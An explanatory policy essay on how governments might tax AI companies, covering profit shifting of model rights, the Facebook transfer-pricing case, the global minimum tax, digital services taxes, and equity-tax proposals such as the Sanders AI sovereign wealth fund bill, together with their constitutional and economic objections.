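Taxing profit avoids the yearly valuation, but officials still have to decide which country the profit belongs to. That depends heavily on which subsidiary owns the legal rights to the model. A contract can give an Irish or Bermudan subsidiary the right to a model's earnings in Europe and Asia, even if engineers in San Francisco trained the model and it runs on servers in Virginia.

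### Selling the rights to a subsidiary

Profit shifting means arranging a company's affairs so that its profit appears in a low-tax country. Suppose an American laboratory has a model that will earn $20 billion from foreign customers. It sells the foreign rights for $5 billion to its own subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax rate. The parent owes 21% US tax on the $5 billion, or $1.05 billion. The subsidiary earns the $20 billion, deducts the $5 billion it paid, and owes 5% of the remaining $15 billion, or $750 million, which brings the total tax to $1.8 billion.

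If the subsidiary had paid the full $20 billion for the rights, all the profit would have been reported in the United States and the tax would have been $4.2 billion. The low price saves the company $2.4 billion in tax, even though no engineers, servers or customers have moved.

Tax law tries to prevent this through the arm's-length standard, which requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed to. The standard works well for office furniture, but nobody sells the rights to a leading AI model to an unrelated company. The company and the tax office therefore each hire economists to estimate the price in a hypothetical sale.

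A single underpriced sale to a subsidiary can shift profit for many years. Under a cost-sharing arrangement, the subsidiary buys into the existing technology and pays part of the parent's research costs, and in return it owns the foreign rights to later versions. A laboratory that underpriced its first model could therefore keep the foreign profits from the next five models in the subsidiary.

### Facebook's Irish rights

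Facebook, now Meta, made an arrangement like this with an Irish subsidiary in September 2010. The subsidiary made yearly payments for the rights to Facebook's technology, users, advertisers and brand everywhere except the United States and Canada. Facebook valued these rights at $6.3 billion, while the IRS, the US tax authority, valued them at $19.945 billion.

In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court accepted the IRS's valuation method but rejected several of its inputs. The method forecasts the income from the rights, subtracts what the subsidiary should earn for its own work, and discounts the rest to its value in 2010. Judge Cary Douglas Pugh removed an item called "Other Revenue" from the forecast, let the subsidiary earn 13.9% on top of its advertising sales costs instead of 8%, and used a discount rate of 17.7% a year. With these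 changes, the IRS's model gave about $7.786 billion, which raised Facebook's figure by about a ninth of the $13.6 billion increase the IRS had sought.

The discount rate alone can change such a valuation substantially. A profit of $1 billion in ten years is worth $322 million today at 12% a year but only $196 million at 17.7%. Economists could defend a wide range of rates for an AI company, because most of its profits are in the future and very uncertain. Pugh found that the main experts in the Facebook case had acted as advocates, and wrote that the court had taken their testimony with "a large shaker of salt".

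The IRS also argued that its valuation was consistent with the prices investors paid for Facebook's shares in private sales. The court drew no conclusion from this, because the rules for the chosen method did not mention market prices, which can differ from what a business is fundamentally worth. A tax office that disputed the price of an AI model could therefore fail even if investors had just paid billions for shares in the company.

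Only $1.73 million in tax was at stake for 2010, but up to $9 billion was at stake if the IRS's position were applied to later years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*. The IRS sent its bill in 2016, the trial ended in 2022, and the court ruled in May 2025. In October 2025, the two sides were still disputing how much Facebook owed under the ruling. Facebook had made the transfer before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A dispute of this length over an AI model would end long after everyone had stopped using the model.

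### Correcting the price with hindsight

Tax offices no longer have to rely entirely on forecasts. The OECD has a rule for "hard-to-value intangibles", meaning rights that, when they changed hands, had no reliable comparison and highly uncertain future income. New model weights closely fit this description. HMRC's *International Manual*, the British tax office's guide for its staff, explains that officials may treat later profits as evidence that the original price was wrong, unless the company can show otherwise.

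In the example above, the subsidiary paid $5 billion for rights that earned $20 billion. A tax office could presume that the forecasts behind the price were too low and recalculate the parent's profit. It could not do so if later results changed the proper price by 20% or less, or if both countries had approved the pricing in advance. The rule also stops applying if profits stay within 20% of the forecast for five years after the first sales to outside customers.

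A company can also defend its price by producing its original forecasts and showing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what happened. AI companies will often have a good argument, given how fast Anthropic's valuation rose in early 2026. A large gain also doesn't always mean the price was wrong. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100 billion and is otherwise worth $1 billion, a fair price is $10.9 billion. A tax office that repriced only the successes, as if each $100 billion had been certain, would collect far too much. HMRC's exemption also covers this case, provided the company weighed the chances honestly.

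The United States has its own hindsight rule, and the IRS is using it against Meta. In September 2025, the IRS demanded another $15.89 billion in tax for 2017 to 2019, plus interest and penalties, according to the *Income Taxes* note in Meta's 2025 accounts. The largest issue is the same transfer to Ireland. The demand is about twice what the court thought the rights were worth in 2010, but part of it concerns other matters, and the $15.89 billion leaves out some offsetting reductions in Meta's other taxes.

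Meta calls this a "do-over" of a case the court has already decided (Moses, 2026, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*). The IRS replies that the court ruled on the original price, not on later adjustments. The dispute was unresolved in August 2026. If the IRS wins, the rule will seriously deter companies from selling AI rights cheaply. If Meta wins, a company that has already defended its price in court may be protected from later adjustments based on hindsight.

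Moving rights abroad also saves an American company less than it did in 2010. The United States then generally didn't tax a foreign subsidiary's business profits until the parent received a dividend. It now taxes those profits every year at 12.6%, before giving credit for foreign tax. If the parent keeps the rights at home, much of its income from foreign customers is taxed at about 14%, so moving them saves little. Meta reported 93% of its 2025 profit in the United States and still owed very little US tax on it.

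### Why AI companies may owe little for years

Meta's federal income tax for 2025 was just over 3.5% of its US profit, the lowest rate since its shares began trading in 2012, according to *Meta’s Federal Tax Rate Hits an All-Time Low* (Gardner, 2026). *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* (Gardner, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together owed 4.9% of their $315 billion in US earnings, compared with the official rate of 21%.

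Much of the gap comes from deductions that Congress made permanent in July 2025. Brownstein's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) explains that companies can immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and American research. Quartz reported that servers, networking equipment and cooling systems qualify.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year before equipment costs and buys $10 billion of servers that last five years. If it had to spread the cost over those five years, it would deduct $2 billion a year and owe $1.68 billion in tax each year. With the immediate deduction, it owes nothing in the first year and $2.1 billion in each of the next four. The total is $8.4 billion either way. But if the company buys a bigger batch of servers every year, as most large AI companies have been doing, the new deductions keep postponing the tax.

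ITEP counted $83 billion of federal tax breaks in 2025 at six companies, five of them large technology firms. This figure overstates the permanent loss of revenue, because ITEP compares each company's tax with 21% of its profit, and some of the difference is only postponed. But postponement still matters, since tax deferred until 2032, for example, would not be available to support displaced workers in 2027.

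The AI laboratories are even further from paying much tax. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A company can carry losses forward indefinitely and use them to cancel up to 80% of its taxable profit in each later year. A company with $20 billion of past losses that then made $10 billion a year would owe tax on $2 billion in each of the first two years and $6 billion in the third. Over the three years, it would pay $2.1 billion of tax on $30 billion of profit, or 7%.

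However, a loss that comes from revaluing a company's notes as its shares rise generally doesn't reduce its taxable income. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of about $80 billion in Anthropic's filing came from such a revaluation, and that the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. Congress also limits how fast a company can use past losses if more than half of its ownership changes within three years, which could happen to an AI lab that keeps selling large stakes to new investors.

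Employees' shares may reduce Anthropic's tax more than its past losses do. When shares or options are taxed as an employee's wages, the company can usually deduct the taxed amount from its profit. If Anthropic's staff eventually received all $235 billion of their options and share awards, valued at the offer price, and owed tax on the full amount as wages, the deductions would save the company up to $49 billion in corporate tax. It could take Anthropic many years to earn enough profit to use them.

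The Treasury would still gain overall, because employees would owe up to 37% on the same $235 billion, or about $87 billion. So the income tax on Anthropic's employees could raise far more in the next few years than the tax on the company.

A minimum tax that Congress passed in 2022 limits these deductions somewhat. Companies with average profits above $1 billion must pay at least 15% of a measure based on the profit they report to shareholders, though the tax still allows many credits and fast deductions for equipment. Meta took a $15.93 billion charge in 2025, mostly because it expected this tax to stop it from benefiting from some of its deductions and credits. In early 2026 the Treasury relaxed the treatment of past research costs, which didn't require a vote in Congress. Meta (2026) recorded an $8.03 billion benefit, which left it with a negative tax rate for the quarter.

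### A tax on windfall profits

One response is a windfall tax on unusually high AI profits. It might exempt a 10% return on the money invested in a company and take 30% of anything above that. A laboratory with $50 billion invested and $25 billion of profit would owe 30% of $20 billion, or $6 billion. A tax on a true windfall, like any tax on economic rent, does not discourage investment. But Gordon and Patel warn that such profits are hard to capture under today's tax system and that substantial revenue may be years away.

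OpenAI's accounts show a $20.92 billion operating loss, so it has no windfall profit to tax, however much its shares have risen. Close to half of its $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, which therefore earns some of the profit from OpenAI's customers' spending. A windfall tax on AI laboratories alone would miss that profit.

Congress would also have to decide what counts as an unusual profit. In 2022 the European Union told its members to take at least 33% of fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120% of their recent average. The rule was workable for oil companies, which had decades of profits to compare. An AI company that has always lost money has no useful average, and the formula would treat its first ordinary profit as a windfall. Return on invested money is a better measure, but it should be calculated from profit before the immediate deductions, or those deductions will shrink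 the windfall tax along with the ordinary one.

### The 15% minimum and the American exemption

The global minimum tax applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year. If a group's profit in some country is taxed at less than 15%, that country can collect the difference with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect the difference and divide it among themselves.

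In the earlier example, the subsidiary had $15 billion of profit taxed at 5%, so the top-up would be 10%, or $1.5 billion. The saving from the cheap sale would fall from $2.4 billion to $900 million. The tax is a good defence against profit shifting because it works even if nobody can prove that the original price was too low.

In January 2026, however, 147 countries agreed on a package that exempts American groups from the charges imposed by parent companies' countries and by third countries. Their reason was that US law already taxes these groups' profits strongly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The exemption is optional and covers financial years from January 1, 2026. Anthropic can use it because its parent is a Delaware corporation. At the time, no other country's companies qualified, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

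The American tax on foreign subsidiaries would still take about $1.2 billion from the subsidiary in the example, after credit for taxes paid abroad. The company does only slightly better than it would under the $1.5 billion top-up, although the American tax is easier to reduce because it averages high-tax and low-tax countries. Other governments lose more because they can no longer collect the top-up if the United States taxes too little.

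The exemption also protects profits that American companies earn at home. Without it, other countries could have charged a top-up tax on US profits taxed at less than 15%. Meta's 3.5% might not have triggered one, because the global rules treat most postponed tax as already paid. But the threat of a top-up might have made Congress more careful about permanent tax breaks.

Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. Alvarez & Marsal expect these taxes to become the main protection for developing countries' tax bases. They help a country that has offered a multinational a very low rate, because it can now collect the missing tax itself. A country that only has many customers gets nothing from a top-up, because hardly any of the profit is reported there.

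### Taxing AI where the customers are

Before the Irish arrangement, Facebook guaranteed its Australian sales company 8% on top of its costs and protected it from losses. The profit in Australia therefore depended on what the sales company spent, however much Australian advertisers paid. An AI company can use the same structure, or sell subscriptions over the internet with no local office.

Digital services taxes avoid this problem by taxing revenue. Britain's, introduced in 2020, took 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earned from British users. A subscription to an AI model does not clearly fit any of these categories, so a government would probably have to rewrite such a law to cover it. A tax on the tokens local customers use would have a similar effect to a digital services tax.

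A tax on revenue is easy to collect from a company with no taxable profit, but the amount owed doesn't depend on the company's costs. A 3% tax takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and 60% of the profit of one with a 5% margin. The company may also pass the tax on to its customers. When Britain introduced such a tax, Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown there. Meta records these taxes as general and administrative costs, separately from its income taxes.

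The fairer method is to give each country a share of the company's worldwide profit based on where its customers are. A company can move its weights to Bermuda in an hour, but that would not change where its customers are. OECD members negotiated a limited version for the largest multinationals, which would have divided a quarter of any profit above a 10% margin among the countries where they sell. It never took effect because it needed American ratification, which it did not get. Penelle notes in *The OECD hard-to-value intangible guidance* that the OECD's guidelines still reject dividing the rest of a multinational's profit by formula. Yet California and many other US states already divide company profits according to sales, so the obstacle is more political than technical.

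The table shows what a country with a 25% corporate tax could collect from an American AI company with worldwide sales of $100 billion, including $2 billion to local customers. The company's local sales office costs $50 million a year to run and earns a profit of 8% on that cost.

| Tax | If the company earns a 30% margin | If the company makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax on the sales office | $1 million | $1 million |
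| Domestic top-up to 15% | $0 | $0 |
| 3% digital services tax | $60 million | $60 million |
| The OECD plan | $25 million | $0 |
| All profit divided by sales | $150 million | $0 |

Dividing all of a company's profit among countries according to sales raises the most from a successful company, but countries would need US cooperation or have to break existing tax treaties. The digital services tax raises less and tracks profit less closely, but it is the only option in the table that a customer country could introduce by itself and collect significant revenue from while AI companies report losses.

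### Countries that buy AI from abroad

A small country may still be unable to keep such a tax. In June 2025 Canada withdrew its 3% digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Canada gave way even though it has a large economy and had spent years preparing the law. A poorer country that exports mostly to the United States could lose more from a tariff than it would collect from AI companies.

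Larger markets have done somewhat better. In 2025 Meta paid $884 million of income tax in Brazil and $652 million in India, both more than the $567 million it paid in Ireland. Meta does not explain why in its accounts. Both countries withhold tax on many payments that local businesses make for foreign services and technology. They could do the same for business subscriptions to AI models, though treaties often restrict this. A foreign supplier may also raise its price to cover the tax.

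Value added tax is the easiest tax for most countries to apply, because many already require foreign companies to charge it on digital services. If households bought half of the $2 billion of AI in the table, a 20% rate would raise $200 million. But households would probably pay most of that, and businesses can usually reclaim the tax on what they buy, so the tax would take little from the owners of AI companies.

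A country can also tax its own businesses on what they save by using AI. Suppose a local insurer replaces $100 million of wages with a $30 million subscription to an American model. Its profit rises by $70 million, and a 25% corporate tax takes $17.5 million of that. If the government used to collect 35% of the wages in income tax and social contributions, it loses $35 million until the workers find other jobs. A 3% digital services tax on the subscription brings back only $900,000. If competition forces the insurer to pass the whole saving on to its customers through lower premiums, the government doesn't collect the extra $17.5 million of corporate tax either.

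## Could the state take shares instead of cash?

An AI company can go for years without a taxable profit, but it always has shares and can create more at almost no cost. Under an equity tax, a company hands over its own shares instead of cash. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the American law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, proposes such a tax on every company that owns generative AI, with a public fund to hold the shares.

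Anthropic has about 18 billion shares, so under a 5% tax it would issue about 950 million new ones to the fund. The fund would then own 5% of the company, and nobody would need to value the shares or raise cash. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent 5% less of the company.

At $88.91 a share, the fund's stake would be worth about $80 billion. A 5% levy on the seven founders alone would raise about $7.5 billion. The difference comes from Amazon, Google, employees, pension funds, charities and foreigners, many of whom owe little or no US tax on their shares. In Bearer-Friend and Polcz's example, the United States could not charge a Saudi state fund a wealth tax but could dilute its stake. A founder gains nothing by moving to Monaco, because the company pays. It doesn't matter which subsidiary owns the model weights, since a share in the parent company covers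 all its subsidiaries.

The drawback of an equity tax is that a teachers' pension fund loses the same percentage of its holding as a founder does. This makes the tax less progressive than a levy on billionaires, though it raises far more at the same rate.

Officials would still have to decide which companies owed the tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the Treasury define AI and check a company's tax return against what it tells investors and customers. They want the state to hold only a minority stake, so they would charge the tax once, because even a low annual rate would eventually give the state control.

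### Half of what?

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont turned the idea into a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and published the text on June 18, 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Fortune (2026) described it as a one-time 50% tax on each company's stock, a description that could mean two things.

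Under the bill, a company must pay the tax entirely in new shares, and the Treasury must hold 50% of all shares "immediately after the tax has been paid". A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 more, giving the public 100 out of 200, and existing owners would lose half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* interprets the bill the same way. Issuing only 50 new shares, half the existing number, would give the public 50 out of 150, or a third.

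*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. For a fund that owns half of the taxed businesses, this implies that they are worth $14 trillion in total. A one-third stake would be worth about $4.7 trillion.

A total of $14 trillion must include much more than the AI laboratories. The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. It counts related companies together so that nobody can avoid the tax by splitting a business. The tax has no sliding scale, so a start-up near the threshold would be better off turning customers away. With $199 million of AI receipts it would owe nothing, but with $201 million it would owe a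 50% stake in itself, even if it had never made a profit.

### Break-ups, moves abroad and seven commissioners

The bill gives companies 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, then taxes only the AI part. Google would have to split its models and AI data centres from its search engine, although the search engine uses the models. AT&T had about two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s, and its local networks were much easier to tell apart.

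No company with another line of business may hold an AI company either. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon and Google to give up their Anthropic shares, worth about $308 billion at the offer price. That is more than three times the value of the shares Anthropic sold in its record listing. The two companies could distribute the shares to their own shareholders instead of selling them, but 90 days is very little time even for that.

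American companies have often tried to escape US tax by arranging for a foreign company to buy them. Under the bill, the foreign buyer would count as American if the AI company's old shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count if managers ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. The bill makes an exception for groups that do substantial business in their new home country. If Anthropic moved its legal home to Ireland but kept its engineers in San Francisco, it would still owe the tax.

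The bill's definition of an AI company covers foreign companies, but the Treasury could hardly make a Chinese laboratory issue shares, so some foreign competitors would probably escape the requirement.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund, with no more than four from one party. The president would choose them from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court has weakened such limits on removal in recent years, so the commission might be less independent than Sanders intends.

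The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives as they could on each company's board. These representatives could prioritize worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment over profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

Companies must issue the new shares in the same classes as the old ones. Anthropic would therefore owe the fund a second Class F share, to match the founders' share, which carries 50.1% of the vote. If the two shares split that 50.1% equally, the fund would have half of all the votes. That would usually be a majority of the votes cast, because many small shareholders don't vote. Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envisage this much control in their article, but they have since defended the bill.

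### Turning shares into money

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, which Sanders's office says would start at more than $1,000 per person. But shares provide cash only if the company pays a dividend or the fund sells some of them. AI companies typically pay no dividends, as the tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*

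The fund's half of Anthropic would be worth about $800 billion, so 5% would be $40 billion a year. To provide that through a dividend, Anthropic would have to pay out $80 billion a year, because private owners would receive as much per share as the fund. That is almost as much as Anthropic raised in its listing.

The fund could sell 5% of its remaining shares each year instead. Its stake in a company would then shrink from 50% to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a later article by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, says a fund this large could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That is true for only a few years. Avi-Yonah exaggerates in the other direction by warning that there may ultimately be no revenue left. The fund would never run out of shares, and its value would still grow if share prices rose by more than about 5.3% a year. But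 it would lose votes as it sold, so the commissioners would have to choose between raising money and keeping control.

They might choose control. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares, so Congress could approve a payment the fund didn't have the cash to make. Borrowing against the shares would help only while their value grew faster than the interest on the debt.

Valuation is still a problem here, though a milder one, because the fund must calculate 5% of its value. For unlisted companies, the bill uses the latest transaction price or an appraisal. A mistake could make the fund spend too much, but it would not overtax anyone.

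Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if they fell by half, so would the amount available to pay the public, perhaps after people had come to depend on the payments.

### Owning the companies you regulate

The libertarian Cato Institute objects most to the conflict of interest. *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven, 2026) compares a government that owns shares in companies it regulates to a referee with money on one of the teams. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) adds that a regulator might avoid rules that lower the value of the state's shares, and that officials might give government contracts to companies the state partly owns. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that reduced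 the value of AI companies by 10% would cost the public $700 billion on paper.

The bill bans commissioners from owning AI shares and from working for an AI company for five years after they leave office. It also requires them to publish their votes every quarter. These rules address personal corruption, but they don't remove the government's interest in a high share price.

A better reply is that the government already has a financial interest in companies' profits. The economist Dean Baker, whose work Avi-Yonah describes, sees the 21% corporate tax as a partnership in which the state receives about a fifth of a company's profit. Baker has suggested that companies give the government shares instead of paying the tax. So Sanders's proposal would greatly enlarge a conflict of interest that already exists.

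The American Action Forum worries about the bill's effect on competition. Federal law prohibits one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, but Sanders's commissioners would send representatives with identical goals to the boards of all the competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but that ban would be hard to enforce if every representative voted the same way for the same reasons.

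Avi-Yonah thinks the state needs more control over AI companies and prefers a "golden share", which lets a government veto certain decisions even if it owns almost none of the company. Avi-Yonah also warns that voters would blame a government with board seats for any harm AI did. A golden share would raise no money. The state could raise money with non-voting shares, but they would give it no control. Most of the difficulties with the Sanders fund come from trying to get both money and control from the same shares.

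Sanders cites public wealth funds in Norway and Alaska as precedents. DeHaven replies that both grew from oil and mineral revenue that already belonged to the state. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models from humanity's shared knowledge, so the public has a claim on them. This is a reasonable moral argument, but the funds also differ in what they own. Norway's has more than $2 trillion spread over thousands of companies, according to Prospect, partly to reduce the country's dependence on oil. The AI fund would hold $7 trillion in a single industry. If AI companies did badly, the fund's payments would fall at the same time as the companies' tax bills.

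### Investors who expect to pay again

A one-time tax cannot discourage investment that people have already made, but it can discourage new investment if they think the government will repeat it. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of another 50% equity tax expects to lose, on average, a tenth of a new company's eventual value.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that the tax would reduce investment, but think the gains from AI are probably large enough to withstand it. But they do little to reassure investors that it wouldn't be repeated. In their later article, they point out that if every company listed in the United States gave up 2% of its stock, the proceeds could pay for a trillion-dollar reparations fund.

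Under the Sanders bill, investors would know in advance that the fund would receive more shares. Whenever a company issued shares after the first payment, including to employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make raising money from new shareholders very expensive.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first payment, and the fund and the private owners each own half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth exactly what it costs, which raises the company's value to $110 billion. The fund still owns half, or $55 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. The old private owners are left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They would break even only if the data centre added $20 billion to the company's value.

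Borrowing the $10 billion would not trigger the tax, so AI companies would borrow as much as they could, which is dangerous for a business with uncertain profits. Congress could fix this by dropping the charge on later shares and letting the fund's stake shrink as the company grew. Companies might then issue few shares before the tax and many after it, though this would be a smaller problem with a 5% tax than with a 50% one.

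### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. For a wealth tax, this would produce absurd rates. Suppose two states have five million people each, but one has $1 trillion of taxable wealth and the other has $50 billion. To raise $10 billion from each, Congress would have to charge 1% in the rich state and 20% in the poor one.

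Head taxes and taxes on land are clearly direct. In 1895 the Supreme Court extended the rule to taxes on income from property. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in response in 1913, lets Congress tax income without dividing the tax among the states by population, but it does not mention wealth. In a 2012 case about health insurance, the court remarked that it had continued to treat taxes on personal property, which includes shares, as direct. Supporters of a wealth tax answer that the original meaning of "direct" was much narrower, and that the court has never ruled on a modern wealth tax.

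The court could have settled part of this in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned shares in an Indian company that sold farm tools and had never paid them a dividend. In 2017, Congress taxed them on their part of the company's accumulated profits, and they owed $14,729. The court upheld the tax seven to two because the company itself had received the income and Congress could treat it as belonging to the shareholders.

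By the same reasoning, Congress could probably tax Anthropic's shareholders on the company's profit each year, whether or not it paid a dividend. That tax would raise nothing while the company made losses. The majority said it was not deciding whether Congress could tax wealth or unrealised gains. But four of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions saying that a gain must be realised before it counts as income. The Court could therefore strike down a federal tax on founders' unsold shares if one more justice agreed.

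An equity tax has a somewhat better chance because the company owes it. In 1911 the court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation because it was an excise, which Congress need not apportion among the states by population. Sanders accordingly calls his equity tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". But the 1911 tax took a percentage of profit, whereas his would take half of the ownership. Even Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that an equity tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. They also reasonably think the scope of the rule on direct taxes is far from certain.

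States do not have to follow that rule, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested that California could adopt an equity tax on its own. Proposition 42 has probably barred California from doing so since November 2026.

Another objection is that the plan violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The law professor Ilya Somin made this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026). If a court agreed, the government would owe shareholders the market value of what it took, which would make the fund pointless.

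Courts have no exact test for when a tax becomes a taking. A charge is more likely to count as a tax if it applies to a broad group, pays for general public purposes, and takes money or other interchangeable property. It looks more like a taking if it singles out particular property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that listed shares are nearly as interchangeable as cash and that diluting shares does not confiscate them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

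The oyster case is weaker support than it seems. In 2015 the court ruled that the government must compensate raisin growers for a programme that had required them to hand over as much as 47% of their crop. It said the oysters were different because they were wild and belonged to the state, while the raisins were private property. Anthropic's shares are more like the raisins. Sanders's bill declares AI to be "a public resource", which would make it more like the oysters, but Congress can't change who owns something merely by declaring it public. The raisin programme was not a tax, so that case doesn't settle whether a tax could be collected in shares either.

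A small tax paid in non-voting shares would be much easier to defend than one that took half the company and seats on its board. Letting companies pay in cash instead would also help, although officials would then have to value the shares.

### Gifts, promises and purchases

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an equity tax in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain size would have given 2.5% of their value in shares to an American Equity Fund, and landowners would have paid 2.5% of their land's value in cash. If the fund had kept the shares, it would have owned half of each company after about 27 years. But Altman wanted to distribute the shares and cash to all adult citizens, so the state would not have gained control of the companies.

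OpenAI made a much smaller, voluntary proposal in 2026. It offered to donate 1% to 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. A gift avoids the constitutional problems because the company isn't forced to make it.

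Bearer-Friend and Polcz think companies that give shares voluntarily would expect weak regulation in return, and that a later administration could cancel the deal. Huddleston and DeHaven, who oppose the equity tax, also doubt that such gifts are voluntary, since the government controls contracts and permits that AI companies need. Both concerns are reasonable. A company could be buying favours or giving in to threats, and the public might never find out which.

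A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had in mind annual profits above about 1% of the world's economic output, which today would be more than $1 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned.

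The high threshold keeps the expected cost of signing low, because most companies will never have to pay. It also means the clause would raise nothing from a company with modest profits, even if its shares were worth trillions. A company that did reach the threshold would have a strong incentive to break the promise or move profits to a business that never signed it, so the clause works only if courts can enforce it.

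The government can also buy shares. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already promised Intel this money, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. DeHaven counts more than 20 companies in which the government has stakes or similar rights. When the state pays the market price, it gains only if the shares later rise. In Intel's case, the government also turned a subsidy into a purchase. Two former officials who ran the CHIPS programme, quoted by Avi-Yonah, warned that this could leave Intel at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that still receive grants.

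The table shows what each arrangement would give the public from an AI company worth $1 trillion.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | Price the state pays | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $500 billion of voting shares | Nothing | No |
| Altman's 2021 fund | $25 billion of shares in the first year | Nothing | No |
| OpenAI's offer | $10 billion to $50 billion of shares | Nothing openly | Yes |
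| Windfall clause | Cash if profits become enormous | Nothing | Yes, until it signs |
| Buying 10%, as at Intel | $100 billion of shares | $100 billion | Yes |

Buying a stake as large as the one Sanders wants would cost $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year. The government would have to borrow most of the money, and taxpayers would still owe it if AI shares crashed.

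## Would taxing AI capital shrink the investment behind it?

A tax shrinks investment when it makes a project not worth building. Suppose investors want at least 10% a year after tax before they will pay for a data centre. If the data centre earns exactly 10%, a 30% tax on the return leaves them 7%, and nobody builds it. If it earns 40% because its owner has few competitors, the same tax leaves 28%, and the owner builds it anyway. The government could take 90% of the return above 10% without stopping the project, since the owner would still keep 13%.

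Most economists therefore want governments to tax rent heavily and the normal return lightly or not at all. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out the usual reasons. People who save are postponing consumption, so a tax on the return is an extra tax on later purchases. At 5%, $100 of savings grows to $432 in thirty years. If a 40% tax cuts the return to 3%, it grows to $243, which is 44% less, but a saver who spends the money after one year loses less than 2%. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved that a government can redistribute more efficiently by taxing earnings than by taxing some purchases more than others, provided that the amount people work doesn't affect which goods they prefer.

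A tax on a productive input does a different kind of damage. If a compute tax makes AI more expensive for an insurer, the insurer may keep processing claims by hand, even though a model would do it at lower cost before tax. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with good enough taxes on final purchases should not tax inputs. Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

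### The case for a zero tax, and what overturned it

In the mid-1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd went further and concluded that the tax on capital should fall to zero in the long run. Their models assume people who live forever and a government that keeps its promises about tax rates far in the future. In Judd's model, capitalists live off their investments and workers spend everything they earn. The government can tax capital and give the money to workers, but Judd found that it should eventually stop, because the tax shrinks the stock of machines, which lowers wages.

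Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the conclusion does not follow from the same models. The best tax depends on how people react to a tax they expect years ahead. The tax lowers the reward for saving, which encourages people to save less, but it also leaves savers poorer later, which encourages them to save more now. If the second effect is stronger, a government can announce that taxes will rise and get decades of extra saving and higher wages before it collects the higher taxes. In Judd's model, the best tax on capital then rises over time instead of falling, and the best tax on wealth approaches 100% if the government has no spending of its own and cares only about workers.

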